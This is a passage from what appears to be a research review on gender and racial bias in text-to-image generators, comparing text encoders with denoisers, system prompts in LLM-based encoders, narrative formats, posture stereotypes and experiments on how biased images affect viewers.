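Changing either the text encoder or the denoiser alone removed nearly all the gender bias. This seriously weakens any argument that a part must be the source of the bias because changing it makes the pictures fairer, since by that reasoning the encoder and the denoiser would each be the source. The results for race better support correcting both parts, although four occupations are a small test.

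Mansi and colleagues also have a practical argument. A denoiser learns to work with the embeddings of a particular encoder, so after a large change to the encoder, a prompt for a nurse may produce pictures without one. They found that this happened when they adjusted only the encoder, and adjusting the denoiser afterwards fixed it. *LightFair*, however, changed only the encoder and reported pictures that matched their prompts slightly better than before. The size and type of change probably matter more than which part of the model is changed.

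They also say that the denoiser's internal associations resemble those of the text encoder. They measured these associations by generating a picture for each phrase and calculating which of the denoiser's weights most affected the picture's CLIP score. Because the encoder supplied the embedding for every picture and CLIP scored the result, some of the resemblance may come from CLIP. Measuring the denoiser's own bias would require giving it an input that doesn't carry the encoder's bias.

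On the evidence so far, a biased text encoder can skew a generator's images, and correcting the encoder often reduces the skew a lot. No experiment has shown how much of the skew in Stable Diffusion comes from the encoder, and the denoiser probably causes some of it.

### One vector for each word

A bias score is also hard to connect to the generated images because the usual association test uses a single summary vector, whereas Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives one vector for each token.

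The denoiser reads these vectors through a calculation called cross-attention. Each region of the unfinished picture produces a query, and each token's vector produces a key and a value. If Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, the result is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax turns the match between a region's query and each key into weights that add up to 1, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. A region that is becoming a face can therefore draw mostly on "nurse", and one that is becoming a wall mostly on "hospital".

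A summary can hide a bias that the denoiser uses. Suppose that the vector for "nurse" leans towards women by 0.06 and the vector for "hospital" leans towards men by 0.06. Their average has no lean. But if the face region gives "nurse" a weight of 0.8 and "hospital" a weight of 0.2, the region receives a female lean of 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.06, or 0.036. The real calculation transforms the vectors first, so the leans would not carry over exactly. A summary can also be biased when the vectors that matter for the face have little bias.

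The studies summarise the prompt in different ways. *LightFair* compares texts with pictures, so it uses CLIP's summary vector, while Mansi and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens. In the balanced experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues, each prompt was a single word with a single vector, so no summary was needed, but real generators don't represent prompts this way.

Results from Open-Sora illustrate how much the type of vector may matter. When Zhong and colleagues edited CLIP's summary vector, the average automatic bias score for "CEO" and "doctor" fell from 0.121 to 0.025. When they edited the token vectors from Open-Sora's other encoder, the language model T5, the score was 0.122. They call the T5 result an overcorrection, though the score doesn't show whether the correction was too strong or too weak. T5 was also trained differently from CLIP, so the type of vector may not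 be the only reason for the different results.

Researchers could separate the encoder's contribution from the denoiser's by averaging the token vectors for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" position by position. The prompts have the same structure, so the average would give the denoiser an input halfway between the two. If Stable Diffusion still generated mostly women, the denoiser would be the likely cause. If it generated about equal numbers of men and women from the average, but mostly women from the prompt "a nurse", the encoder would be the likely cause. The averaged vectors might be unlike anything the denoiser was trained on, so researchers would need to check that the images still showed recognisable nurses. The test needs no training, and anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion could run it on hundreds of occupations.

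## Newer image generators and harms that counting men and women misses

Most experiments on biased text encoders used versions of Stable Diffusion that depend on CLIP. Many newer image generators combine CLIP with a language model or use a language model instead. In these generators, a CLIP association score covers only part of what the denoiser receives, or none of it.

### From CLIP to language models

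FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has two text encoders. T5, a language model from Google, provides a vector for each token, and CLIP provides one summary vector for the whole prompt. In this respect, the usual association test suits FLUX.1 better than it suits the original Stable Diffusion.

Changing CLIP's summary vector alone can change the gender of the person FLUX.1 draws. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) averaged the shift in this vector from adding "male" or "female" to prompts for ten occupations. They then applied the shifts to two other occupations at increasing strength. The carpenters in the images became women at a strength of about 0.75, and the nurses became men at about 1.5. T5's vectors may also carry gender information, which this experiment doesn't rule out.

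The strength of the shift needed to change the gender shown in the images could also measure bias. Two occupations whose images all show women get the same result from a count, but one might need a much larger shift before men appear.

Generators such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image encode prompts with a language model that can also follow instructions and write. The developer places a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions, before the user's words. The language model's vectors for each word depend on the text before it, so "a botanist" gets different vectors under different instructions. The denoiser normally receives these vectors, not any text that the model could write. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the encoders and default instructions of four such generators.

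| Generator | Text encoder | Default system prompt, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | Write an enhanced prompt with visual details such as colours and textures |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Describe the colour, shape, size and position of objects and the background |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral Small | Focus on objects, their attributes and actions, and don't speculate |
| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Generate high-quality images that follow the user's instructions |

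None of these instructions mentions anyone's gender, age or ethnicity. Researchers can study how the instructions affect the embeddings because the developers have released the models. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro are proprietary, so outsiders can examine the images they generate but can't run an association test on their text encoders.

### Does the system prompt add bias?

Park, An and colleagues compared these four generators with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of FLUX.1. They generated ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, which ranged from bare occupations to long descriptions. Their bias score, which covers gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, is the fairness discrepancy that Mansi and colleagues also used, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The study used three gender categories, so an even split between men and women would score 0.5 if the third category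 never appeared. Qwen-Image's gender score of 0.925 corresponds to a majority of roughly 95%.

The paper concludes that generators that use language models as text encoders are consistently more biased. The difference is small, though, and depends on which AI model labels the pictures. With InternVL3, Qwen-Image scored 0.867 and SANA 0.862, while the four older generators scored between 0.806 and 0.842. With GPT-4o, one version of FLUX.1 scored 0.886, higher than SANA's 0.859. The generators also differ in their denoisers and training data, so even a consistent difference wouldn't show that the text encoder was responsible.

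Removing the system prompt from a single generator is a better test. The researchers first measured the effect on the embeddings of 256 occupations, subtracting each occupation's cosine similarity to female words from its similarity to male words. Removing the prompt reduced the average lean toward male words from 0.030 (0.712 for male words and 0.682 for female words) to 0.013 (0.705 and 0.692).

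They also had the language model write a response to each neutral prompt and counted words such as "he" and "woman". This form of generative probing needs no separately trained decoder, because the encoder itself can generate text. Gendered words were common with the system prompt and much rarer without it. This may simply be because SANA's system prompt requests a detailed description, which will often need a pronoun, whereas a model that receives only "a botanist" might reply with a definition. A fairer control would be a different system prompt that also requests a description.

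The decoded text and the pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. The paper presents this as a sign that bias spreads from the text stage to the pictures. But if both showed men in 75% of cases, they would agree on gender 62.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa would show whether the agreement is higher than chance would produce.

The effect on the pictures matters most. These are the bias scores for the bare occupations:

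| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed instructions to be fair | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| New instructions for each prompt (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt more than halved the male lean in the embeddings but lowered the bias in the pictures by only 0.014 and 0.010. Across all the prompts, SANA's gender score rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. Most of the bias in the pictures must therefore come from something other than the system prompt. The change in the association score poorly predicted the change in the pictures' bias.

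Other instructions had a larger effect. FairPro, the paper's own method, asks the language model to consider which stereotypes a prompt might trigger and then write a new system prompt that avoids them. This reduced bias the most, although SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. A general instruction to be fair slightly increased bias in both generators.

Bias in such a generator therefore depends on both the encoder and its instructions. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 both use Qwen2.5-VL but give it different system prompts, so one association score for Qwen2.5-VL can't describe the bias in both generators. Swapping their system prompts would show how much the prompts contribute to that bias.

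A language model can also add a stereotype more directly, by rewriting the prompt before the generator starts. When Park, An and colleagues had a model expand their neutral prompts, it turned "a credit analyst" into a young woman in her late twenties and added "his weathered face" to the description of "a cab driver". FLUX.2 offers this kind of rewriting as an option. Counting gendered words in the rewritten prompt should predict the pictures well, because the generator receives that text.

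### The same scenario as a photograph, a storyboard and a comic

The type of picture a user requests also affects which stereotypes appear. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, tested four proprietary generators (GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro) and two open ones. Each of their 140 prompts describes two people and leaves open which one has a certain trait or problem. In one, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help with an event.

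The researchers requested each scenario as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. They then judged by hand whether the result fitted the stereotype, reversed it or left the question open. On average, 25.9% of the proprietary generators' photographs fitted the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The study's figures for neutral results make it possible to work out how often the pictures reversed the stereotype:

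| Format | Fits the stereotype | Reverses it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Storyboard | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| Comic | 44% | 38% | 18% |

Park, Min and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but a simpler explanation is that a story has to show who did what. Reversed stereotypes increased more than stereotypes did, from 12% to 38%. Among the pictures that showed who did what, the share that fitted the stereotype fell from about two-thirds for photographs to 54% for comics, which made comics the least biased format by this measure.

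Both measures are useful. People who read the comics will see more stereotypes than people who look at the photographs, and a reversed stereotype in one comic doesn't undo the harm of a stereotype in another. But this increase doesn't show that the generators are more biased towards stereotypes when they draw comics.

A low score can also be a sign of poor ability. The two open generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, left the question unresolved in 93.6% of cases, largely because they didn't follow the prompts well enough to depict the scenario.

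The stories also contained biases that these labels don't record. When the truck driver failed to help, the comics showed confusion or incompetence, but when the optometrist failed to help, they showed a busy schedule. A few test videos had similar patterns, and Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver's failure.

A single score for the text encoder can't capture these differences. The similarity between "truck driver" and "incompetent" is the same whether the user wants a photograph or a comic, but the share of stereotyped results rose by 18 points with the change in style. The share was also 7.2 points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones.

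Changing the scene seems to matter less, at least for gender and clothing. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations with four generators, including Qwen-Image. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a suitable setting and activity, and others added unrelated ones. The usual gender, clothes and tools mostly persisted. Three of the four generators showed every dancer as a woman with all three kinds of prompt. A score for an occupation's gender may therefore apply to many scenes, even if it can't predict what happens in a comic.

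### The man works and the woman poses

Counting men and women becomes pointless when the user specifies the gender. A publisher might request "a woman working as an engineer" precisely to avoid a stereotype, and the generator will nearly always draw a woman. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, examined how generators then depict her. They studied 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ. Their method has four steps:

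1. The generator draws a man and a woman in the same occupation from the same random noise, so the gender word is the only difference.
2. Google's Gemini describes each picture, including the person's activity, gaze, posture, clothes and tools, without mentioning gender.
3. A program groups the phrases into more than 500 visual concepts. The researchers fix this list before they compare men with women.
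4. Gemini checks which concepts appear in each picture, and the researchers calculate the differences.

In all four generators, women were less often shown performing a task or looking at their work than men, and more often shown idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. Men more often had the tools of the job, and watches and glasses that were not in any prompt.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of women performing a task was 6 percentage points lower than the share of men according to Gemini, and 19 points lower according to Anthropic's Claude. These average differences are less stark than the paper's summary that men do the job while women pose for the camera.

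The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it tended to be larger for jobs that few women do. When the prompt was just "a woman" or "a man", both posed. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. Zhou, Abhishek and Derdenger (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, had already found that women looked younger and smiled more than men in pictures from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2.

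Specifying gender can also skew features the prompt leaves open. Park, An and colleagues found that the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair.

The occupations with the largest gaps in posture and activity differed across the four generators, with correlations between their rankings of only 0.04 to 0.45. Three of the generators use T5 as a text encoder, so sharing an encoder doesn't seem to make generators depict the same jobs in the same way.

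Methods that only count people can't detect this pattern, because the requested woman appears in the image. Benchmarks of cropped faces can't detect it either, because the crops don't show tools or posture. An association test could detect it only if the test included phrases such as "smiling at the camera" and "operating a machine".

Generative probing can reveal such differences if researchers examine the whole image, as Kazemi and colleagues did when they noticed the half-dressed female students. With newer generators, a researcher could also have the text encoder describe a male and a female engineer and compare the verbs. This first check would take little effort, although the images might differ from the descriptions.

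The posture gap seems to arise early in denoising. The first 10% to 20% of the steps fix most of the layout. When Chakraborty and colleagues used the prompt for one gender in the early steps and then switched to the other, the second gender appeared in only 50% to 81% of the pictures from three of the generators. To reduce the gap, they average the denoiser's predictions for "man" and "woman" in the early steps, then use only the prediction for the requested gender. This removed 58% to 72% of the gap due to occupation and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of the pictures.

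With FLUX.1, averaging the text embeddings kept the requested gender in 84% of the pictures, compared with 98.6% for averaging the predictions. An embedding halfway between "man" and "woman" evidently doesn't keep the early picture neutral, which further complicates any experiment that uses an averaged embedding to test the denoiser's own bias.

Counting people by ethnicity can also miss harms, because a generator could draw the right number of Middle Eastern men and still make them all look alike. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion XL gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. They detected this uniformity by measuring how similar the pictures of each group were to one another.

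### Do biased pictures change what viewers think?

Some evidence that pictures affect people's beliefs comes from ordinary web images. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans search Google. One group searched for pictures of occupations, another for news text about them, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

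On average, the group that searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 farther from zero than either other group did. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The text group rated "model" −0.32, for example, while the picture group rated it −0.62. The picture group also had a stronger implicit bias than the control group, even three days later, but not significantly stronger than the text group. The researchers call this part of their results suggestive.

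The experiment shows that pictures can strengthen the associations people report, but the average effect is small. Participants gave each rating right after choosing a picture, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just seen. The experiment also compared pictures with text and did not test skewed pictures against balanced ones.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) made that second comparison with pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. Its three experiments had 1,881 participants in total. Most participants viewed sets of four pictures for prompts such as "a physicist", and the researchers controlled how many showed women. An Implicit Association Test then measured how strongly participants associated brilliance with men rather than women. The table shows the average scores, and higher scores mean a stronger association with men.

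| Pictures | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All workers fit the stereotype | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| All workers reverse the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't increase the bias. Reversed stereotypes halved it in the first experiment but had no such effect in the third. In the second, they reduced it significantly only compared with people who had seen no pictures. Across the three experiments, reversed stereotypes lowered the score by an average of about 0.04 compared with pictures of objects. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.08 to an increase of 0.01, so the true effect could easily be zero.

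These results don't show that stereotyped pictures are harmless. Participants saw only 48 pictures of workers in one short session, after a lifetime of similar images, so seeing a few more may not have had a measurable effect. People who used image generators more often held more sexist views, but this correlation doesn't show that the pictures caused those views.

In a preregistered survey experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues found that AI-made faces from a range of groups reduced participants' racial and gender biases, while less inclusive ones increased them. Labelling the faces as AI-made didn't change this. Their results may differ from those of Sim and colleagues because the two teams measured different things, and a belief about who works in a profession is probably easier to change than an automatic association between men and brilliance. An experiment that used both measures and followed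 people for several months would be more informative.

Sim and colleagues also asked participants what image generators should show. In reply, 44% chose the real proportions of men and women in each occupation, and 32% chose equal numbers. Only 4% chose reversed stereotypes, the one kind of picture that had reduced bias in any of the three experiments.
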